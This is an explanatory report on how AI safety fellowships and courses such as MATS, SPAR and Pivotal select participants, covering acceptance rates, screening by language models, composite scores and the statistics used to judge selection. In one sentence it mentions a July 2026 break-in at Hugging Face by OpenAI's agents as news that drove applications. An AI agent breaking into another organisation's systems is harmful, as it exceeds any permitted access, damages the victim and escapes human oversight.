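# How AI safety training programs select their participants

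## How selection works, and how it is measured

AI safety is research that tries to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, including the risk that very capable systems act against human intentions and resist correction. Nonprofits and AI companies provide much of the training through fellowships, mentorships and courses outside university degrees. Most of these programs now reject the great majority of their applicants. Participants often go on to work in the field. MATS, a research fellowship, reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It is hard to tell how much of this the fellowship caused, since it selected people who were already likely to enter the field.

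### Kinds of program

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a full-time fellowship in which researchers (mentors) supervise projects by the people admitted (fellows). MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a program for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest to date, which was to run from June through August in Berkeley and London. Applicants apply to streams, each led by one mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda. MATS likens this to applying to PhD supervisors. Pivotal Research uses the same model on a smaller scale, with about 25 fellows who spend nine weeks in London, each with an external mentor. Its shortlisted applicants record a short video interview, complete a task that the mentor sets, and then have a personal interview.

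Each laboratory fellowship is run by a single company. For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered four months of funded, full-time research under its own researchers. It selected fellows through an application and references, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. Such fellowships also serve as recruitment, though they do not guarantee a job. Anthropic reports that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI asks applicants for references and prioritizes research ability over specific credentials.

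SPAR offers part-time, remote mentorship that students and employees can fit around other commitments. BlueDot Impact teaches courses, mostly online in discussion groups. ARENA teaches the programming side of alignment research in an intensive in-person course.

### The evidence, and how far to trust it

Programs publish little about how they choose participants. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, compared the programs' publications and found that the organizations with the most money shared the fewest details. It named MATS and ARENA among those that publish reports.

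By far the most detailed account of selection is a website, *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, dated 10 May 2026. It contains 31 analyses of applications, mentors' evaluations, alumni publications and survey answers from five MATS cohorts. Its stated purpose was to inform the design of selection for autumn 2026. The site has no named author and is not hosted on MATS's domain. The data almost certainly came from MATS's internal records, but MATS does not appear to have publicly released, acknowledged or withdrawn the work. There is also no sign of peer review.

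Whoever produced the site apparently used an AI assistant. The site refers to "project memory", and one of its pages, *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, cites a file called CLAUDE.md, the name Anthropic's coding assistant uses for its standing instructions. That is a reason to check the prose against the tables, though not to discard the numbers. The prose and tables sometimes disagree. According to the text of *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but the table on the same page shows it falling from 44% to 35%. In such cases the table is the better guide, although a few of the tables also disagree with each other.

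The analysis identifies cohorts by number, which means little to an outsider. MATS's alumni pages place cohort 6.0 in summer 2024, and its call for applications to cohort 7.0 gives dates from 6 January to 14 March 2025. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (MATS, 2025) describes cohort 8.0, in summer 2025. Cohort 9.0 is "Winter 2026" on MATS's application page but "spring 2026" in the analysis, and the program's own name is safer to use.

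| MATS's number | Season | Who reviewed applications |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | Each stream |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | Each stream |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | Each stream |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | Each stream, with some central review |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | Central review first, then streams |

MATS scheduled Cohort 11.0, its autumn 2026 program, for 28 September to 4 December. It is the first autumn cohort, part of MATS's move to three fellowships a year.

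The last column of the table is based on *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* In central review, the program's own staff or software assesses an application before mentors see it. This practice may not have started when the table indicates, because another page of the analysis, *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, already uses central review scores for summer 2025.

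Under the older system, applicants dealt with each mentor separately. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who answered questions from 13 mentors, got interviews with three, and accepted an offer from another mentor whose questions the applicant hadn't had time to answer.

### One application to MATS in summer 2026

Applicants to the summer 2026 program first completed a general application, which was open from 16 December to 18 January and which MATS expected to take one to two hours. The form asked about their background, experience and motivation, and had them pick one or more tracks, which are broad research areas such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy & Strategy. A large language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. According to *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of the 2,203 applications passed this screen.

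Next, language models graded the materials against rubrics. In the Empirical track, which about three quarters of applicants had chosen, a weighted sum of the grades (the composite score) largely determined who advanced. Across all tracks, 1,187 people went no further and 804 reached the mentors.

Those 804 chose specific streams and applied to them. The streams took an active interest in 519, which usually meant inviting them to an interview or a work test, a task that resembles the research a fellow would do. Each stream then drew up a preference list, and the 189 applicants who appeared on at least one list count as ranked. Only ranked applicants can get an offer, but not all of them do, because, as *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out, the size of the cohort limits offers but not rankings. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 ranked applicants on a waiting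 list. By the count in *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted.

| Point reached | People | Share of all applications | Offers as a share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted an application | 2,203 | 100% | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 6.3% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 15.7% |
| Drew interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Ranked by a stream | 189 | 8.6% | 66.7% |
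| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | |

The last column shows why an acceptance rate needs a stated denominator. The same 126 offers amount to 5.7% of applicants or 15.7% of those who reached mentors. The 5.7% is based on 2,203 completed applications, after the removal of seven duplicates, and excludes an unknown number of people who started the form but did not finish it. Pivotal reports an acceptance rate of around 3% without stating the denominator, so a comparison with MATS is rough at best.

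Mentors filtered out a larger share of applicants than central scoring did. Central scoring removed 60% of the people who reached it, while the mentors' streams left 76% of theirs unranked. The analysis describes central scoring as the most aggressive filter, which is correct only in absolute numbers. Its text also makes the mentor stage look less selective than it was, because it puts the share of applicants ranked at that stage at about 30%, while the figures in its table give 23.5%.

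The 804 conflicts with the page on matching, which puts the number of applicants at the mentor stage at 1,059. Using that number would lower their acceptance rate from 15.7% to 11.9%. The counts for the Empirical track alone also differ, with 638 people at that stage in the funnel and 791 on the page on the composite score. Different definitions probably account for at least this second gap, because the funnel relies on a field that records the furthest stage each person reached, while the composite-score page includes everyone with a list of stream applications on file. None of this affects the 5.7%, but the 15.7% is best read as somewhere between a ninth and a sixth.

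Offer rates also vary by track. Offers went to 6.4% of people who chose Empirical, 5.2% of those who chose Theory and 2.2% of those who chose Compute Infrastructure. Many applicants chose several tracks, and the funnel counts a person's offer under every track they selected, so these rates are not the odds of getting a place in that track.

For winter 2027, MATS has kept its sequence of general application, central evaluation and mentor review. Applicants now also take a 20-minute reasoning test at the start, and a matching process at the end combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

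### Three measures and a distortion

Whether a process like this picks the right people is a statistical question, and most of the evidence takes one of three forms.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a score separates selected applicants from the rest. Suppose a program scores five people and selects two. The selected pair scored 8 and 5, and the other three scored 6, 4 and 3. The selected person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings of a selected person with an unselected one, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to the decision gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

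MATS's composite score does about as well as the toy example. The composite-score page gives it an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether any stream would rank an Empirical applicant. AUC differs from the share of predictions that are correct. Streams ranked only 147 of the 1,683 Empirical applicants, so a forecaster who predicted failure for everybody would be right 91% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

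Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same people. It runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (exactly reversed). Say that staff place four applicants first, second, third and fourth, and a mentor places the same four second, first, fourth and third. Everyone has moved by one place. The standard formula, due to Spearman, is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between a person's two places and n is the number of people. Here it gives 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

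Values in real selection data tend to be much lower. *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* compares the composite score with individual streams' rankings of their applicants, and the median correlation is about 0.20. If both orderings reflect bell-shaped distributions, they agree on roughly 57 of every 100 pairs of applicants, compared with 50 expected by chance.

R squared, or variance explained, applies when the outcome is a number, such as a mentor evaluation (a mentor's rating of how a fellow performed during the program). If three fellows have ratings of 6, 7 and 8, guessing the average, 7, for each gives squared errors that add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If a formula that uses their application data predicts 6.5, 7 and 7.5, its squared errors add up to 0.5. That is a quarter as much, so the formula explains three quarters of the variance and R squared is 0.75. With a single predictor,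 R squared is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 explains only 25% of the variance.

The analysis measures how well application features predicted mentor evaluations in three cohorts, and reports an R squared of 0.08 for winter 2024–25, 0.34 for summer 2025 and 0.26 for winter 2026. The page with these figures summarizes them as under 25% in every cohort, but the last two are higher. The sample sizes are also uncertain. That page lists 57, 67 and 55 fellows, while the overview in *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37, 58 and 55. In samples this small, adding even worthless predictors can raise R squared substantially. The winter 2026 model used at least seven predictors for 55 fellows, and seven columns of random numbers would reach about 0.13 on average, so a good part of the 0.26 may be noise.

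Range restriction can distort all three measures, because a program only sees how the people it admitted performed. Suppose a test ranks six applicants from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest), and that if all six joined, they would rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 4 in performance, respectively. The rank correlation between test and performance is 0.83, so the test is excellent. If the program admits only the top three scorers, their test ranks are 4, 5 and 6, their performance ranks are 5, 6 and 4, and the correlation is -0.5. Anyone who looked only at these three would conclude that higher scores predict worse performance, even though the test correctly kept out the three weakest applicants.

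In summer 2026 one large MATS stream set its own five-hour research-engineering test. *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the results with the composite scores of the 87 people who completed it. The rank correlation is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so their composite scores were close together, and a near-zero correlation among them is weak evidence about the correlation among the 2,203.

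Going back to the full pool does not fully correct for this. The composite score's AUC for being ranked is 0.82 in the full pool but 0.68 among Empirical applicants who had reached the mentor stage. Part of the drop comes from range restriction, so 0.68 understates how well the score predicts ranking. But 0.82 overstates it, because the score itself kept many low scorers from reaching the mentors, and applicants who don't reach the mentors cannot be ranked.

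## Rising application numbers and falling acceptance rates

The acceptance rate at MATS fell steeply between 2022 and 2025. Ryan Kidd of MATS puts it at 33% in summer 2022, the first round with open applications. For summer 2025 he gives 4.3% of people who applied at the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. In summer 2026, 5.7% of all applicants received offers and 4.9% (108 people) accepted them. Both figures are higher than the comparable 4.3% for 2025, so the rate appears to have risen slightly, whether Kidd counted offers or fellows who took part.

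### Did MATS's pool double?

*Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, the overview page of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection, reports that the applicant pool roughly doubled, from 878 in winter 2024–25 to 2,210 in summer 2026. The table on the analysis's applicant pool page lists both numbers as "completed applications", but they almost certainly count different things.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), another page of the analysis, labels the 878 as completers in its method note, along with 1,454 for summer 2025 and 1,296 for winter 2026. The 2,210 figure counts every application on file for summer 2026, including seven duplicates and those rejected in the early stages.

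MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows. That is 6.7% of 1,454, which fits Kidd's "about 7%" of people who completed every stage. Dividing 98 by his 4.3% gives about 2,280 people at the first stage, slightly more than the 2,203 of summer 2026. On a like-for-like basis, the pool did not grow between the two summers.

Before that, completed applications did rise, by 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025 (1,184 to 1,454) and by 48% from one winter to the next (878 to 1,296). The claimed doubling is also measured from the smallest of the five pools. Applications for autumn 2026 and winter 2027 have since closed, on 7 June and 6 September, but MATS does not appear to have announced how many people applied to either round.

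### Rates at other programs

SPAR has had the clearest recent surge in applications. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs it, reports 6,000 in the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expects to accept "well over 500" people, or a little over 8%. Applicants can apply to several projects, and Kairos does not state whether the 6,000 are people or project applications. If they are project applications, each person's odds are better than 8%.

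An applicant who blogs as yeedrag put the acceptance rate for SPAR's autumn 2025 round at around 18%, and believed that ERA, an in-person fellowship, made offers to about 1% of applicants. Both figures are second-hand, but Pivotal itself reports a typical acceptance rate of 3%.

| Program and round | Acceptance rate | Denominator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 33% | Not stated | Program |
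| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% | First-stage applicants | Program |
| MATS, summer 2025 | About 7% | Completed every stage | Program |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | First-stage applicants | Unsigned analysis |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | About 18% | Not stated | One applicant |
| SPAR, latest round of 2026 | Over 8% | All applications | Calculated from program's figures |
| Pivotal, typical round | About 3% | Not stated | Program |
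| ERA, one recent round | About 1% | Not stated | One applicant |

Anthropic, ARENA, LASR Labs, GovAI and AI Safety Camp do not appear to publish current acceptance rates. For Anthropic, it would be hard to define which applications to count, because it runs several cohorts a year and reviews applications on a rolling basis.

A member of Pivotal's team guessed that acceptance rates across programs had stayed largely constant for about two years because capacity had grown along with interest. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS's flat numbers between the last two summers fit the guess, but SPAR's latest round does not.

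### Why applications can outgrow places

Programs can handle more applications with little extra work, particularly if software does the first screening, but each additional participant needs a mentor, funding and, for in-person programs, a desk and housing.

Mentors are scarce at SPAR and often have more strong applicants than open slots. At MATS, the supply of willing mentors has not been the main limit. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit 80, so it had to choose among mentors as well as applicants.

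Money is the more obvious constraint at MATS. In a fundraising appeal for its 2026 programs, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS admitted a third of its applicants in 2022. Matching that rate in summer 2026 would have required about 730 places instead of 120, and the extra 610 would have cost roughly $25 million at that price. The cost per fellow has probably risen since, as MATS offers winter 2027 fellows a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, not counting housing, food and travel.

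SPAR avoids most of these costs because it is remote and part-time and pays no stipend. It has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over. But its applications grew 2.5-fold in six months, faster than a program can recruit mentors and staff.

Publicity and news quickly affect how many people apply. MATS advertised more widely for summer 2023, including through mentions on popular YouTube and TikTok channels, and expected the average quality of applicants to drop somewhat. Many recent applicants to Kairos cite Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Kairos also says that many more applications now seem weak, while the number of strong ones has grown more slowly. A strong applicant's chances have therefore probably fallen by less than the overall acceptance rate.

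Part of the growth may also come from the same people applying more often. Suppose 1,000 people want a fellowship and five programs have 40 places each. If each person applies to one program, spread evenly, each program gets 200 applications and accepts 20%. If everyone applies to all five, each program gets 1,000 applications and accepts 4%. In both cases, 1,000 people want a place and 200 get one. Without a count of distinct applicants across programs, nobody can tell how much of the fall in acceptance rates comes from people applying to more programs. Reapplication has a similar effect over time, and about 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied in an earlier round.

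### The hours it takes

MATS shortened its general application form for summer 2026 and expects it to take one to two hours. At that rate, 2,203 applicants would spend between 2,200 and 4,400 hours on the form in total, or 17 to 35 hours for every offer made.

Applicants who advance have more to complete after the form. Yeedrag recorded spending 22 hours on an earlier MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual streams, two on a coding assessment and three on a work test. MATS rejected the application. Yeedrag also applied to six other programs, including Astra (a fellowship run by the research center Constellation), MARS (a mostly online mentorship program) and an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

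| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 15.5, plus a coding test reused from MATS | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Place, after an initial rejection |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Declined the final interview |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI | 3 | Undecided at the time of writing |

One applicant, Yeedrag, spent about 60 hours in total on applications and counted as an applicant in seven pools. This is only one person, who was probably diligent, and hours vary a great deal with strategy. At the mentor stage of MATS's summer 2026 round, some people applied to one or two streams and others to 20 or more.

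Programs have tried to reduce the work of applying. Pivotal Research cut its main form to under an hour for most people and each mentor's section to 15 to 30 minutes. MATS's central review also saves applicants time, because people rejected before the mentor stage no longer write answers for individual streams. However, shorter forms probably attract more applicants, because applying takes less time.

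### Pivotal's expected-value formula

Pivotal shortened its form partly because of a calculator it had built to help people decide whether to apply. The calculator treats an application as a bet:

expected value = P × (F + I − C) + V − H

P is the probability of acceptance. F is the financial value of the fellowship, I is its intangible value (contacts, mentorship and the good the work might do), and C is what the applicant would otherwise earn or gain. V is the value of what the applicant learns from applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. H is the hours spent applying multiplied by the value of an hour.

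One of Pivotal's examples is a student who values an hour at £20 and needs four hours to apply, so H is £80. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and benefits and £8,000 in intangible value to this student, who would otherwise earn £3,000, so the net gain from being accepted is £12,500. At Pivotal's estimated base rate of 3.5%, the sum is 0.035 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or about £368. Applying is worthwhile if the probability of acceptance is above 0.56%.

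A second example is a professional who values an hour at £60, needs three hours to apply, values the fellowship's intangible benefits at £10,000 and would give up £16,000 in salary. For this person, the fellowship is worth £1,500 more than the alternative. At a 3.5% acceptance rate, applying has an expected loss of about £118, and it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 11%. The two cases differ mainly in what each person would give up, so the acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to whether applying makes sense.

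A discouraged applicant objected in the comments, among other things, that 3.5% is an average of very unequal chances. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 35 places, and 70 outstanding candidates have a 40% chance each. Those 70 take 28 places on average, which leaves seven for the other 930, or a chance of about 0.75% each. At that chance, the expected value for the student above drops to around £24. Pivotal concedes in its post that P is the hardest number to estimate, and advises people to compare themselves with past fellows.

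The commenter also argued that job seekers would otherwise spend the time on another application, perhaps one with better odds and more feedback. Pivotal replied that the value placed on an hour already accounts for this, and that what applicants would do instead of the fellowship matters far more because the fellowship takes over a hundred times as many hours as the application. It gave the same answer to the complaint that repeated rejection is demoralizing, saying that someone who hates applying can value an hour at £200. This is consistent, but it changes the advice, because at that rate the student with a 3.5% chance would lose about £350 by applying.

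Pivotal accepted another objection outright. A person's current job may also have intangible value, and C should include it.

The formula can also overstate the benefit of applying if applicants follow Pivotal's suggestion and count the good that their research might do. If they don't take the place, somebody else will, so their contribution is the difference between their work and that of the next person on the list. That difference may be small when many strong people apply. Pivotal notes that each application slightly lowers everyone else's chances, but the formula has no term for this effect.

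### Whether competition rewards the wrong people

Kidd has said that the bar for entry to MATS has risen with every program for four years. A critic who hires for another organization in the field replied that the quality of the median participant had clearly fallen over the last few cohorts. The critic said that half of the fellows at the end of a program could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The critic attributed this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. MATS is the most prominent way into the field, so ambitious people have the strongest reason to tailor themselves to its criteria.

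Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and to rising technical ability, as seen in mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. From his own experience, he thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. The critic replied that the falling rate is no defense, because stiffer competition creates the pressure to game a selection process. The critic also said the ratings might be rising because more mentors now want machine learning skill and little else.

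Kidd largely agreed with that last point but regards the change as an improvement. He added that most of the technical mentors whom the critic rates highly seem to look mainly for research ability, and to think that fellows can learn strategy and research taste on the job. The critic also thinks people can often learn these skills later, but is pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about catastrophic risk. The critic believes that the field needs future leaders and that large employers instead create demand for people to fill existing teams.

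A third participant in the discussion preferred to look for people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, and thought few fellows did. Short programs discourage fellows from pursuing that understanding, because a visible project helps their careers more than three months of thinking.

Much of this is a disagreement about what MATS should select for, which acceptance rates can't settle. The narrower claim about gaming is easier to examine. Suppose an application's score is the sum of ability and polish, which vary equally and independently in bell-shaped distributions. If a program takes the top 33% by score, its fellows average 0.8 standard deviations above the pool in ability. If it takes the top 4.3%, they average 1.5 above. Polish rises by the same amount as ability. Tougher competition would make fellows worse only if the pool itself changed, for example because a prestigious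 program attracted people who are good at applying but indifferent to its purpose. The critic believes this has happened, which is plausible, but a falling acceptance rate doesn't show it.

Mentors' ratings don't give either side much support. In the unsigned analysis of MATS, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. They neither rose steadily, as Kidd described, nor declined, although his claim also covers earlier cohorts. Mentors change between rounds and may adjust their standards, so flat ratings could hide a real change in either direction.

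One result does fit the critic's worry. Mentors tended to give fellows with higher coding scores lower marks for alignment with the program's mission, with rank correlations of -0.29, -0.33 and -0.14 in the three cohorts compared. But range restriction alone could produce this pattern, because someone admitted despite a weak coding score probably had other strengths, such as commitment.

### Proposals for a shared application

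Applicants can already reuse some materials across programs. Yeedrag was able to reuse a coding score and references from MATS when applying to Astra, and found that answers written for MATS's general form needed little change for most other programs.

Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database in which organizations share information about program participants and job applicants with their consent. Kairos hopes the database will become a base for other tools, including a unified application system for research programs, which has no launch date yet.

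Many US colleges use a well-established shared application form, the Common App. According to Common App's *End-of-season report, 2024–2025* (2025), about 1.5 million people used it to apply to 1,097 institutions in the 2024–25 season. The number of applicants rose by 5% and the number of applications by 8%, with the average per applicant rising from 6.64 to 6.80. A shared form for AI safety programs would save applicants time on each application, but they might well use that time to apply to more programs, which would further lower every program's acceptance rate. It would also let programs count how many different people apply, which they can't work out from their separate totals.

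If several programs rely on the same assessment in a shared record, a mistake in it can lead all of them to reject an applicant, whereas separate reviews give each person several independent chances. Kairos says that candidates will always be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it and opt out. That would help with factual errors, but less when a reviewer misjudges someone's potential.

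## Application forms, research proposals and central scoring

### What the forms ask

Most programs start with a written form. For winter 2027, MATS asks applicants about their background and requires two answers of about 200 to 600 words each, plus one to three more for any track that sets its own questions. They also name two referees and take the 20-minute reasoning test, which covers numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a first stage of mainly short essay questions that should take about two hours, after which ERA interviews roughly the top 20%. GovAI, a London organization that researches AI governance, combines a written application with a short test of abstract reasoning, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

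Other programs split the writing between a general form and questions from individual mentors. In Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*, people who pass the general stage have one week to complete mentor applications, which may take up to two hours each. For Astra's empirical stream, Constellation asks for a resume and at least two references, and applicants can add samples of existing work, such as published papers. Submitting a sample adds no work for people who already have one, but the option does little for those who have never had a reason to write one.

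Essay questions take up both applicants' and reviewers' time. When MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, announced a fellowship in technical governance, a reader suggested starting with checkboxes, a CV and links to past work. MIRI's organizers had already shortened the form so that it took 45 to 60 minutes, but they replied that they often rely on free-text answers even for a first screen. A commenter then asked why they didn't use a single question and state what they were looking for, so that applicants who already knew would have no advantage.

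Some programs explain what they want from applicants. BlueDot's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) reported that 54% of the people rejected from one round of its alignment course had been too vague about how they would have an impact, and another 35% had misunderstood what the course was about. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that applicants name the tools, models and papers they have worked with instead of claiming "ML experience". Specific answers are easier to check and compare. But they are also easier to write for someone who already knows the field, so a vague answer may reflect little exposure to the field as much as a lack of thought.

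### Research proposals

A research proposal names a question, explains why the answer would matter and describes how to find it. It is meant to show whether an applicant can choose good research as well as carry it out. One of GovAI's criteria is "judgement", which it defines as prioritizing between research directions and having good intuitions about which are feasible. SPAR advises applicants describing an experiment to explain the rationale, the data they expect, how they would interpret it, and how the result would advance AI safety.

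Many programs leave the choice of project until after admission, and some make it for the applicant.

| Program | Who chooses the project | When |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Mentor | Before people apply |
| LASR Labs | Program offers several, participants state preferences | First week |
| MIRI | Fellow, from a list or independently | First week |
| MATS | Usually fellow and mentor together | Early weeks |
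| GovAI | Fellow, with a supervisor's input | After two weeks |
| ERA | Fellow, with staff | After admission |
| AI Safety Camp, project leads | Applicant | During the application |

When a mentor sets the project, the application only has to show that the applicant can do it. This suits people who have a particular skill, such as fine-tuning models or legal analysis, but have not yet worked out what the field needs. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, says that learning to recognize promising projects often takes many years. It helps participants practice this in the first week, so requiring the skill from applicants would make little sense.

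A proposal written without the program's help directly tests whether an applicant can develop a research idea, but it also favors people who know a researcher willing to point out a bad one. AI Safety Camp, an online program, partly addresses this by giving feedback before it judges proposals. For the January 2026 camp, prospective project leads filled in a template and revised it in response to the program's comments. Anyone who applied on time was guaranteed a call with a member of the team. The idea did not have to be original, but applicants had to understand it and know why they wanted to work on it.

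Asking applicants to revise their proposals after staff feedback shows how they respond to criticism, which is a large part of working with a mentor. However, a revised proposal mixes the applicant's thinking with the staff's, and a call with every applicant would take a great deal of staff time at a program the size of MATS. AI Safety Camp asks only project leads, who need previous research experience, to revise their proposals. Other participants apply to join the leads' projects.

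At MATS, some streams ask for a longer proposal, but only after central review has reduced the number of applicants. The proposal doesn't commit applicants to a project. Fellows often refine or replace their first idea, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that they traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program. An application proposal is therefore better read as a sample of the applicant's reasoning than as a plan.

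### The composite score

The composite score that MATS gave Empirical applicants in summer 2026 runs from 0 to 4. It combines the language models' grades as follows:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

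Take an applicant with 3 for research skills, adjacent relevance, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Technical execution comes to 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.5. The composite is then

0.50 × 3 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.275 + 0.875 + 0.45 = 2.60.

The same person would score about 2.83 with directly relevant experience and about 2.23 with distant experience. Empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.46, so relevance alone could determine whether this applicant scored above or below that average.

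The multiplier has more effect than is obvious from the formula. For this applicant, going from adjacent to direct relevance adds 0.225 points, while a whole extra grade in machine-learning engineering adds 0.175. A researcher from a distant field with the top grade of 4 gets credit for 2.4, less than a directly relevant researcher graded 3. This weighting suits a program looking for people who can start work quickly, but it is less suitable for one that also wants to bring in strong researchers from other fields.

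### How well the score predicts mentors' choices

The composite score predicts whether an applicant was ranked with an AUC of 0.82 across the whole Empirical pool. That figure is inflated because the composite was also used to screen applicants before they reached the mentors. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC is 0.68.

A lottery can produce the same effect. Suppose 100 applicants draw random numbers, the 40 with the highest numbers go to mentors, and the mentors pick ten of them without seeing the numbers. Each person picked has a higher number than all 60 applicants not sent to mentors and, on average, half of the 30 the mentors turned down. Each therefore outranks an average of 75 of the 90 applicants who were not picked, which gives an AUC of 0.83 even though the numbers contain no information about the applicants.

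MATS screened applicants less strictly than this, because many low scorers reached mentors by other routes. The table shows each fifth of the Empirical pool, using figures from the composite-score page of the unsigned analysis. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Composite score | Reached mentors | Ranked, out of everyone | Ranked, out of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
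| Lowest fifth | 16.4% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 29.7% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Middle | 31.2% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 57.9% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

In the whole pool, streams ranked people in the highest fifth by composite score 32 times as often as people in the lowest. Among those who reached mentors, the ratio was about five. By a rough calculation from these figures, the composite would still have had an AUC of about 0.7 in the whole pool if mentors had chosen at random from the people they saw.

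Range restriction makes the 0.68 an underestimate, but some of the agreement may come from mentors following the score, which would push the figure too high. The analysis's overview of the 2026 process suggests showing streams a second score "next to the global composite", which implies that mentors could already see the composite.

The text accompanying these tables overstates how sharply the score separates people. It gives the top tenth a 60–70% chance of being ranked. At that rate, more than 100 people in the top tenth would have been ranked, but only 97 in the entire top fifth were.

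*How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* makes a more consequential mistake about low-scoring applicants. It divides 575 Empirical applicants at the mentor stage into tenths by composite percentile, claims that the lowest tenths "essentially never get ranked", and recommends automatically rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile. But its own table shows that streams ranked 19.0% of the lowest tenth, 6.8% of the second, 30.4% of the third and 1.6% of the fourth. Automatically rejecting everyone below the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in that table, or a quarter. Some of the 32 probably reached mentors because somebody had spotted a strength that the composite missed.

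### Testing the weights

MATS chose the composite's weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* checks them on 480 Empirical applicants who had reached mentors and had every grade on record. Streams ranked 65 of these applicants. The paper fits a logistic regression to find the combination of grades that best separates those 65 from the rest.

| Component | MATS's weight | Fitted weight |
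|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

On this group, the existing weights have an AUC of 0.674, equal weights for all five grades have 0.675, and the fitted weights have 0.710. The small advantage of the fitted weights is probably exaggerated, because the page describes no test on applicants other than those used to fit them. With only 65 ranked people, the confidence intervals also overlap heavily.

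The regression gave machine-learning engineering, the largest part of technical execution, a slightly negative weight, which the analysis set to zero. The three technical grades probably overlap, so the regression may have assigned the weight for what they share to mathematics and software engineering. The zero therefore doesn't establish that mentors don't value machine-learning engineering.

The analysis also included tests of other relevance multipliers, but none improved the AUC by more than 0.01. It describes the current values as "essentially optimal", but the result could also mean that the multipliers hardly matter among people who have already reached mentors. The values tested for distant experience ranged only from 0.4 to 0.7, so none of the tests removed that penalty.

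All these tests are limited because they measure how well the weights sort applicants who reached mentors, and MATS used the weights to decide who those applicants were. Equal weights might have sent forward a noticeably different group, and the data can't show whether mentors would have liked that group more or less.

### People advanced below the line

*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines three routes by which applicants reached mentors without relying on their composite score. These applicants offer the best clue to what the cutoff misses.

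The largest route to the mentor stage relied on a language model's recommendations for particular streams. Excluding one stream that ran its own process, 118 people advanced this way and mentors ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants at the mentor stage. Mentors therefore considered about nine people for each one they ranked, compared with about five overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable mentors' time is and how good those 13 people were.

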